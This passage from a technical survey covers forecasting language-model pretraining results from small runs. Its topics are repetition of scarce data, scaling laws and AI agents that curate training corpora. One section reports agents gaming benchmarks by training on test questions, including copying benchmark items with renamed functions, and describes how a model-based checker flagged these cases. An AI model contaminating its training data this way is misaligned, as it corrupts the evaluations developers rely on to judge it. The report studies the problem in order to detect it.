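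Developers can better predict the effect of a data choice from a small model by measuring the probability that it gives to the correct answer. Accuracy changes only when the correct answer becomes the most likely one, but the probability can rise long before that. On two programming tests that were too hard for small models, using probability instead of accuracy raised the share of correct choices between corpora from near chance to 80 per cent. With about the compute needed to train a model of 10 million parameters, comparing probabilities identified the better corpus more than 80 per cent of the time on these and several other tests. It did not help with two mathematics tests, and accuracy predicted better close to the full scale.

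Magnusson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to several model sizes for each corpus and compared the extrapolated scores. None of the eight fitting methods predicted the better corpus more accurately than ranking the corpora at a single small model size with the same compute. Extrapolation can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another at a larger size, which a ranking at one size always misses. But each fitted curve has its own error, which is probably often larger than the difference between two corpora. The measured curves crossed often, but random variation made it hard to tell which crossings were real.

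These results come only from settings where text was abundant. The largest runs used 100 billion tokens, while DCLM-Baseline alone has 3.8 trillion, so scarcity is unlikely to have changed the ranking. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text overtook filtered text only after much heavier repetition than in these runs.

### Repetition mismatch

A small run can favour the wrong data because it repeats a scarce source fewer times than the large run will. Suppose a developer plans to train on 200 billion tokens and wants 10 per cent of them to come from a textbook collection of 1 billion tokens. The large run will need 20 billion textbook tokens, or twenty passes through the collection. A test run of 10 billion tokens with the same mixture needs 1 billion textbook tokens, or one pass.

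The proxy run will make a large share of textbooks look better than it is, because it trains on fresh textbooks while the large run will train mostly on repeated ones. In the effective-data formula, with Muennighoff and colleagues' R* of 15.4, twenty passes over the collection are worth as much as fresh data 11.9 times its size. An average textbook token is therefore worth only 60 per cent as much in the large run as in the proxy run, and a token in the last pass is worth about 30 per cent as much. Overfitting, which the formula leaves out, would lower these values further.

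To correct the mismatch, the developer can give the proxy run a random sample of 50 million tokens, one twentieth of the collection. Training on one billion textbook tokens then takes twenty passes over the sample, the same number that the large run makes over the full collection. The method works for any share of the mixture, as long as the developer shrinks the run and the scarce source by the same factor.

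In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how much this correction helps. They mixed FineWeb, which was large enough that none of it had to be repeated, with either 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles (WikiText) or 120 million tokens of PubMed medical abstracts. They searched for the mixture with the lowest loss on the scarce source after about 3.8 billion training tokens. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture was 15 per cent WikiText, or about five passes through the WikiText data.

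Zhou and colleagues used proxy runs a sixteenth as long as the full run. When the proxy runs had access to all of WikiText, their estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points. The results favored training on WikiText alone, which took two passes over it in the proxy run but would have required 32 in the full one. Cutting WikiText to a sixteenth of its size for the proxy runs reduced the error to 10 points. With PubMed, the same change reduced the error from 70 points to 15.

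The correction saves compute, but another method can be more accurate. A developer can leave the mismatch uncorrected, find the best mixture at two or more training lengths, and extend the trend. For the largest model and WikiText, this gave an error of 9 points with two lengths and 1 point with four. For each mixture tested, two lengths use 19 per cent of the final run's tokens and four use 94 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a single corrected run. Adding more corrected runs did not improve the forecast for that model.

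Correcting the number of passes also introduces a distortion. Cutting the scarce source to a sixteenth of its size leaves the model with 16 times as many parameters per unique token, which makes the overfitting penalty 16 times as large in the simplest law of Lovelace and colleagues. Corrected proxy runs should therefore overstate the harm from repetition and overestimate the best share of web text. That happened when Zhou and colleagues mixed FineWeb with both scarce sources. For a model with 757 million parameters, runs at one corrected length put the best share of web text at 85 per cent, when it was actually 65 per cent. Fitting a trend to runs at two corrected lengths identified the best mixture.

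The distortion was worst for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. In the full run, this model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText, but in the corrected proxy runs it had too few different articles to learn from. The recommended share was off by 55 percentage points, compared with 25 without the correction.

### Passes that suit a small model but not a large one

Zhou and colleagues used the same model size in the proxy and full runs. Developers usually use a smaller model in the proxy run as well, which can change the best number of passes. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied mixtures in which 80 per cent of the training tokens came from a scarce source of 100 million tokens. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters had a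 lower loss after 16 passes over that source than after 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 nats lower than 16 in all 12 paired comparisons, with half as much training.

Using the number of passes that works best for a small model can greatly increase a larger model's loss. On medical papers, the number that was best at 80 million parameters gave a 520-million-parameter model a loss 0.85 nats above its best. On court opinions, the gap was 2.49 nats. These gaps are unusually large because the scarce source supplied most of the training text.

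Wang and Kanamori address this by using the proxy runs to make a short list of how many passes to try. For each number of passes, they measured the gap between its loss and the lowest loss at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extended the trend to the larger model, and kept the three most promising numbers. For both medical papers and court opinions, the short list included the best of the seven numbers they tested at 520 million parameters. Training only those three would have reduced the total compute, including the small runs, by about two thirds. Choosing a single number was less reliable. On Proof-Pile-2, a simple formula fitted to the small models predicted that 4 passes would be best for the large one, but the best number was 8.

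In these experiments, the scarce source stayed the same size while the models grew. Chai and Xiong had found that the best number of epochs hardly changed when unique text grew in proportion to the model. A developer who tests with a model a tenth the size of the final one may therefore get a more accurate prediction by also using a tenth of the scarce source.

### Quality and repetition in one formula

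Developers often give the best documents extra weight, so one corpus can mix text repeated many times with text used once. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, tested how well scaling laws handle such mixtures. They divided English web pages into six bands by quality. Their strictest recipe took 80 per cent of its tokens from the best 5 per cent of the pool. The pool always had as many tokens as the training run, so this recipe went through the best band 16 times at every scale. An ordinary power law in compute, fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, underestimated the loss of larger models.

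Liu and colleagues argue that compute is the wrong input, because it doesn't show how much of the training went on repeated text. They replace it with an estimate of the information a model has learned:

information = the sum over bands of f·M·log K·(1 − e^(−λR/log K))

M is the number of unique tokens in a band, R is the number of passes over it, and K is the total number of training tokens. The constant f is the information per token, and in the fit it falls by about 60 per cent from each band to the next. λ sets how quickly a model learns from a document and rises with model size. Each further pass adds less information, as in the effective-data formula. The loss is 3.74 × information^(−0.044).

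This law, fitted to 27 runs with three recipes, predicted losses for other recipes and for models with up to 7 billion parameters, at roughly 25 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The average error was 0.15 per cent and the largest was 0.96 per cent. The same constants also worked for models trained on many more tokens per parameter.

These errors are small partly because the loss changes slowly with the information. With an exponent of 0.044, a 0.96 per cent error in the loss corresponds to an error of about 24 per cent in the information. For 25 new recipes at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.76, which is high enough to discard poor recipes but not to rank similar ones reliably. In a direct test, the recipe selected using the law for a 2.5-billion-parameter model did better than the preset recipes.

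It is less clear that repetition caused the ordinary law to fail, because an appendix reports similar failures for runs with almost no repetition. The ordinary curves there are fitted to only the three smallest models for each recipe, and a straight line through three points can also predict too low a loss if the true curve bends towards a floor. Some of InfoLaw's accuracy may come from fitting many more runs together.

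These tests also had no repetition mismatch, because the pool grew with the training run. In practice, a developer has a fixed pool and must repeat its best documents more often as training gets longer. The formula accounts for this repetition, so the selection it produces is looser for longer runs. With a pool of 500 billion tokens, the recommended share of text from the best band is 76 per cent for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, but only 40 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion. Liu and colleagues did not train models to check these recommendations.

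### What a loss means for tasks

A correct forecast of loss on web text doesn't by itself tell a developer how well a model will answer questions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the relation between the two, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models from different points in training. They measured the task loss only on the correct answer to each question. The results mostly followed

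task loss = K·(web loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given corpus could reach on the web text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training corpus moved this curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from a corpus shifted it a little. Changing the tokeniser or the architecture moved it only slightly, and model size and training settings had little or no effect. Suppose that two corpora share a κ of 1, an E₁ of 2 nats and an E₂ of 1 nat, but K is 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other. Two models with a web loss of 2.5 nats, one trained on each corpus, will then have task losses of 1.4 and 1.3 nats. A developer who changes the corpus therefore can't reuse the old relation between web loss and task loss.

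A model's task loss can also follow the formula closely while its accuracy never rises above chance, as happened with one model on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions.

Predicting accuracy takes one more step than predicting loss, and the errors are larger. Magnusson and colleagues predicted a loss from compute, then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted separately for each corpus. The better versions of this method predicted the accuracy of the billion-parameter models with a relative error of about 6 per cent, or 3 percentage points. The fit included every smaller model, the largest of which used nearly half as much compute as the target. Predicting accuracy directly from compute raised the error to about 43 per cent.

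Using the full Chinchilla formula for the first step gave an error of 231 per cent, probably because every model had about 100 tokens per parameter. Model size and the amount of data rose together, so the fit could not separate their effects. To measure the effect of data alone, a developer has to vary the amount of data independently of model size.

### Published forecast errors

The table compares forecasts with the results of larger runs. The percentages refer to different losses and scores, so small differences between rows mean little. None of the language-model forecasts with errors near 1 per cent involved a scarce source that the larger run repeated more often than the smaller runs did.

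| Forecast | Scale beyond the fitted runs | Error | Did the data recipe change with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predict before you train*, loss on particle data | 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most | No |
| Liu and colleagues, loss on task answers | About 25 times the compute | 0.15% on average, 0.96% at most | New mixtures, but each kept the same number of passes at every scale |
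| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Chinchilla loss | Up to 4 times the model size | 0.79% or 1.34% on average, depending on the formula | No |
| Roberts and colleagues, loss with 32% rewrites | About 110 times the compute of the largest mixed run | 1.1% | Yes, the best share of rewrites rose |
| Qin and colleagues, loss with fresh and repeated text | 3 to 20 times the model size | 5% to 8% | No, but the runs included repeated text |
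| Magnusson and colleagues, task accuracy | 2.3 times the compute | About 6% with the better methods | No |

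## Forecasting when AI systems select and write the corpus

Small runs can predict a large run's loss to within about 1 per cent when people choose the data recipe and keep it fixed. AI systems now make some of those choices when they score documents, write selection rules, search for new sources and rewrite text. A forecast can still work if the developer freezes these choices and applies them to the large run. It becomes less reliable if the system keeps changing the data after the forecast or selects data using the test whose result is being forecast. Nobody seems to have published a direct check of an advance forecast on a corpus that an AI system assembled.

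### From scoring pages to designing recipes

In the simplest arrangement, a language model rates web pages, and a classifier that needs less compute learns from those ratings and applies them to the web. FineWeb-Edu was filtered this way, using ratings of how educational pages were. Models also write part of the text, and Roberts and colleagues describe model-rewritten text as a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora. NVIDIA built ClimbMix, an English corpus of 400 billion tokens, with a pipeline that groups web documents into clusters, scores them with reference models and reweights the clusters. People designed the procedure in all these cases.

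*Agents* can now write the programs that select training documents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running code and reading the results. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs to choose 14.4 million documents from the ClimbMix dataset, or 2.6 per cent of the total. The programs could use each document's length, topic, variety of wording and perplexity under a small model. After an agent proposed a program, the system trained small models on a sample of the selected documents and gave the agent their score. Agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro produced 1,200 programs.

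Other agents choose data for post-training. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to pick 10,000 of 665,000 training examples for a model that answers questions about images. With ten attempts per session, agents running Claude Opus 4.7 reached an average score of 33.7 on eight benchmarks. Random selection gave 31.9, the better of two published methods gave 33.3, and training on all 665,000 examples gave 37.1.

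In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent ten hours on one GPU to find data, choose a training method and improve a small model on one benchmark. The best agent reached a weighted average score of 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the base models and 51.1 per cent for the developers' own post-trained versions.

These experiments show how an AI system can undermine the four premises behind a forecast from small runs: that the data procedure is the same at both scales, that the data pool doesn't run out, that the selector and generator stay unchanged, and that the evaluation is independent of the selection. Because the experiments used small models or post-training, they don't show how well an agent would assemble a frontier model's pretraining corpus.

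### When the same recipe stops helping

Freezing a recipe doesn't guarantee that its benefit will last at larger scales. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues used models with 125 million parameters to search for recipes, then applied the best ones unchanged to larger models. One search aimed for the lowest loss and the other for the highest score on CORE, an average over 22 tasks. The table shows the loss in bits per byte.

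| Model size | Random choice from ClimbMix | Recipe selected for loss | Recipe selected for CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

The recipe selected for loss began with an advantage of about 0.1 per cent, which had disappeared by 897 million parameters. The recipe selected for CORE did worse than random choice at the size used for the search, but gave the lowest loss at 537 and 897 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, neither recipe beat random choice. A developer who ranked the recipes by loss at the smallest size would therefore have picked the wrong one for the middle sizes.

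A forecast of the loss itself could still have been accurate, because these three columns differ by less than 0.2 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters. But a developer choosing data needs to forecast how much the agent's recipe would help, and that forecast would have failed. At the largest size, the recipe selected for CORE scored 0.273 on it and random choice scored 0.261, but the difference was not statistically significant.

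The test made it hard for any selection rule to win because Meng, Srikanth and colleagues measured loss on a held-out part of ClimbMix, which a random sample of ClimbMix matches by design. One of the two winning recipes took a third of its text at random, and the other took half. Selecting documents purely by score, using a version of the DCLM quality classifier, gave a much higher loss of 0.750 at 1.3 billion parameters.

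### Search effort as another input

A developer could instead let the agent search again at each scale, but this soon becomes impractical. One search of 200 recipes, with four small models trained for each, took about three to five times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model once, as estimated by the rule C = 6ND. The exact figure depends on which parameters one counts. Repeating the search with full-sized models would require hundreds of large training runs.

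When Kang, Li and colleagues increased the number of search attempts from 10 to 50, average scores kept rising, although the training set stayed at 10,000 examples. If search effort grows along with the training run, a scaling law fitted to the results will include the effect of both.

Suppose that β is 0.28 and that each tenfold increase in training tokens comes with extra search that doubles the value of each token. Effective data then grows twentyfold instead of tenfold, and the data term falls by 57 per cent instead of 48 per cent. A fit that leaves out the search would give an exponent of 0.36. That exponent would predict the next run correctly only if the search kept raising the value of each token at the same rate.

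Giving an agent more attempts to revise its training data doesn't always improve the result. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on six benchmarks, using the same 35-billion-parameter model and training system throughout. The agents could revise their data after seeing how each trained version performed. In 14 of the 24 cases, a later attempt beat the first valid one. But in 23 cases the agent continued after its best attempt, and in 18 of those it ended with a lower score.

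By definition, no attempt after the best one can beat it, so the second result is less bad than it sounds. It still matters for forecasting because the last dataset an agent produces is often not its best. Before making the forecast, the developer has to decide which attempt will supply the data for the large run and which measurements will determine that choice.

### Pools that shrink or grow

A developer who keeps the selection rule fixed can still run out of documents. The recipe that Meng, Srikanth and colleagues chose based on loss fills one third of the training set at random. For each remaining place, it draws three candidates, adds random noise to their scores and keeps the one with the highest result. It therefore uses about 2.3 documents from the pool for each one it keeps. The pool, ClimbMix, has 553 million documents, so the recipe can select at most about 237 million, or 16 times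 as many as in the experiment. To select more, the developer must weaken the selection, repeat documents or find another pool.

The best way to select data can change well before the pool runs out. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, filters that performed best in short runs did worse than the unfiltered pool in long ones. An agent that receives feedback only from short runs has no evidence of this change, because a strict filter performs best in every test it sees.

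Agents can also enlarge the pool of data. *DataMaster* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the training algorithm fixed and searches for outside data, storing useful sources in a shared collection for later attempts. The agents in PostTrainBench could also search the web. The forecast will be too pessimistic if an agent finds a large new source after the developer has fitted the scaling law, and too optimistic if the agent relies on a small source that the large run must repeat many times.

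An agent's record of success in small tests doesn't show which of these is more likely. One billion excellent tokens can greatly improve a run of 2 billion tokens but make up only a thousandth of a run of a trillion. Forecasters should therefore record how many unique tokens each source contains as well as how much it helped.

### Changing the selector or the generator

Developers regularly replace the models that select and write their data, so a forecast made with one model could soon be out of date. In the first version of PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2. A later version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9 per cent for the best agent. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list 33.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 on version 1.1, which has stronger protections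 against cheating. Scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable, and they also depend on how well the agents choose training methods.

A model's behaviour can change while its size and family stay the same. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,240 records of agents doing post-training, and its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0 per cent. A forecaster therefore needs to record the exact version of the model that selects the data.

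Different agents also build different kinds of dataset. In AutoData, 91 per cent of the loss recipes that GPT-5.5 wrote used small contests between documents, while 87.5 per cent of those from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 set quotas for different groups of documents. Changing the agent could therefore change how many rare subjects remain in the dataset, even if the goal and the pool stay the same.

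Changing the AI system that selects training data may also change which model generates it. Gao and colleagues examined how agents worked on PostTrainBench and found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used a larger model to produce training data, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 10 of its 28 runs. A scaling law fitted to runs without data from a larger model would be of little use for predicting the results of runs that include it.

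The choice of generator can matter even when the selecting agent stays the same. Kang, Li and colleagues also let an agent rewrite the 10,000 examples it selected. After ten attempts, it reached 34.1 when a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did the rewriting and 32.8 when a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did. The difference is about a sixth of the gain from training on all 665,000 original examples. This was a small post-training experiment, and work on pretraining has found that a larger generator isn't always better. It is therefore hard to predict, without testing, whether a different generator will help or hurt.

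### Choosing data with the test in view

An agent that tries many recipes will find some that score well by luck. In one comparison, Kang, Li and colleagues trained on ten random selections of 10,000 examples. The average score was 31.9 and the best was 32.5, so picking the best of ten gained 0.6 points without any skill at choosing data. To account for this, their main comparison measures the agents against the best random run.

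The problem grows with the number of attempts. Among 20 equally good recipes, the best measured score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and among 200 it will be about 2.7 above. In a side experiment by Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, GPT-5.5's best recipes beat random sampling by 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations. If each recipe's score varied as much as the random samples did, luck alone could explain that advantage. The main result at 125 million parameters is stronger, because the difference was several times the variation between repeated runs.

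Training the winning recipe again with new random seeds removes much of the luck in its result. But if an agent repeatedly adjusts the data to suit one set of questions, its recipe may still suit those questions better than the subject they are meant to represent. Gao and colleagues noticed that tests on a small part of a benchmark were useful early in a search but could later favour gains on that part over improvement on the whole benchmark.

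RSIBench-Data reduces the problem by making agents choose their final model before they see the official result. A developer making a forecast could go further and reserve a set of questions or documents that never affects any data choice. The scaling law would still predict the loss on the usual test, and the developer could use the reserved set to check whether the improvement extends beyond that test.

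### Training on the answers

Some agents train models directly on test data. Rank and colleagues used a language model to inspect the code and data from each PostTrainBench run. It flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents in a newly evaluated group. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, accounted for 12 of these cases in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and repeated them ten times in its training data.

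Other cases were harder to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming questions, changing the function names but not the logic or test cases. It also used a public dataset that contained questions derived from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Someone checking only for the benchmark's own file would have missed those questions.

Some contamination may have been accidental. The function-calling benchmark BFCL stores its test questions in a file labelled as training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them for three of the four base models, although it had elsewhere identified test data as off limits. Telling an agent to avoid contamination is not enough if it can download the test questions.

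The boundary between improvement and cheating isn't always clear. Claude Opus 4.6 checked which BFCL questions its model had failed, then generated training examples for the same kinds of mistake. Human developers also study errors and collect data to correct them. This can teach a model a useful skill, but the benchmark is then no longer an independent measure of that skill.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more likely to find such shortcuts. Their evidence is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The judging model could also have missed some cases or wrongly flagged others. PostTrainBench gives a flagged run the untrained base model's score, so only undetected contamination can raise an agent's published result.

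Contamination can make a forecast wrong in either direction. If the training data for the small runs includes test answers and the data for the large run doesn't, the predicted score will be too high. If the agent finds the answers only while preparing the large corpus, the large model will score higher than an otherwise accurate forecast predicted. Kang, Li and colleagues automatically reject datasets that contain exact test questions or share long passages with them. This check would probably catch the renamed functions but could miss a question that a generator had rephrased.

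### How much a fourfold error changes the loss

An error about the value of data can be large without producing a large error in the loss. Suppose a forecast uses β = 0.28 and predicts a data term of 0.10 nats. After the forecast, an AI system finds data that is worth four times the expected amount. The new data term is

0.10 × 4^−0.28 = 0.068 nats

so it is 32 per cent lower than predicted. If the model's total loss was expected to be 2 nats, the new total is about 1.97, a difference of only 1.6 per cent.

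If the data had been worth only twice the expected amount, the loss would have fallen by 0.018 nats, or 0.9 per cent. Forecasts for ordinary recipes can be wrong by that much, so a forecaster couldn't tell from the result that the AI system had doubled the value of the data. Poor choices of data raise the loss by more than good choices lower it. If the data had been worth a quarter of the expected amount, the data term would have risen by 47 per cent, adding 0.047 nats to the loss.

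The average loss also does not show where the improvement occurred. If the 0.032-nat reduction from the fourfold improvement is spread evenly over the test text, the probability that the model gives to a particular ten-token answer rises by a factor of e^0.32, or about 1.4. If the whole reduction instead comes from a subject that makes up 5 per cent of the test tokens, the loss on that subject falls by 0.64 nats per token, and the probability of a ten-token answer in that subject rises by a factor of e^6.4, or about 600.

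Real improvements are often uneven across tasks. Rewrites, for example, helped with program code but hardly at all with web prose. In PostTrainBench, an agent trained a version of Gemma 3 4B that scored 89 per cent on BFCL, while Google's post-trained version scored 67 per cent. The agent had only one GPU for ten hours, but it could concentrate on a single skill.

Declines in one subject can also offset gains in another. If an agent replaces some medical text with mathematics, the average loss could match the forecast exactly even though the model becomes worse at medicine. A developer who wants to predict a dangerous or valuable skill therefore needs a separate forecast for that skill.

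### Frozen and adaptive systems

AI-run curation could well make forecasting easier. A selection program can apply the same rule to a billion documents, whereas a team of people may change its judgements over several months without recording why. The developer can save the program, rerun it on samples of the pool and fit a scaling law to the results. On this argument, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the program.

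This argument applies to a system that has finished choosing its data. An adaptive system may respond to an unexpectedly high loss by adding another source, changing the generator or relaxing a filter. A forecast made for the original data then no longer applies to the run. The developer could try to forecast the result of the whole process, including the system's later choices, but those choices vary. When Kang, Li and colleagues required Claude to adapt published methods, results ranged from 32.6 to 34.9 under the same instructions.

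Adaptation may still be worthwhile. If an agent discovers halfway through training that one source contains mostly errors, replacing that source is better than protecting the accuracy of the forecast. Human teams make such changes too, but AI systems may make them faster and more often, which would leave less time to repeat the small runs after each one.

To test directly whether forecasts hold when an AI system assembles the corpus, a developer would have to publish a forecast, let the system assemble the large corpus and then train the model. Roberts and colleagues came closest when they accurately forecast the result of a run with 32 per cent rewritten text. But people chose the sources and the four rewriting styles, the rewriter stayed the same throughout, and natural text was plentiful. They also used only web pages collected before 2023 to limit model-written text in the natural part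 of the corpus. Their result supports forecasting with a fixed generator but does not test forecasting with an adaptive one.

### What a forecaster can record and refit

To let others check a forecast, a developer would have to save the final dataset, the selection code, the exact versions of the selector and generator, their instructions and sampling settings, and a list of the documents in the pool. The developer should also record how many recipes the system tried and the scores available to it. The experiments by Kang, Li and colleagues already save much of this automatically, including the selection script, a list of the selected data and the training results for every attempt.

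Once the system has assembled the large corpus, the developer can refit the scaling law before the main run by training a new set of small models on random samples of that corpus. If the main run will repeat a scarce source eight times, the small runs should repeat a smaller sample of it eight times too. The new fit accounts for any sources or rewrites that the system added after the original forecast, but not for changes it makes once training has begun.

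The developer can also measure the value of the agent's choices by training identical small models on the old and new corpora and testing them on the same reserved text. If both corpora share an exponent and a floor, the ratio of their data terms shows how much old data each new token is worth, as it did for the translation filters. If the new corpus lowers the data term by 10 per cent, each new token is worth 1.46 old ones when β = 0.28 and 1.33 when β = 0.366. Comparing the corpora directly is more sensitive than comparing separate forecasts with the result of one large run, because many errors cancel. The developer should repeat the comparison at several sizes, since the advantage in AutoData disappeared as models grew.

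One small search isn't enough to forecast the loss of an adaptive system, so the developer could run several complete searches with the same budget, build a corpus from each and report the range of predicted losses. If the agent may change the data during the main run, the developer could set points at which the agent has to stop, save the current corpus and wait for a new forecast. Keeping the earlier forecasts alongside the revised ones would let others see how much of the final forecast's accuracy came from the original prediction and how much from later updates.
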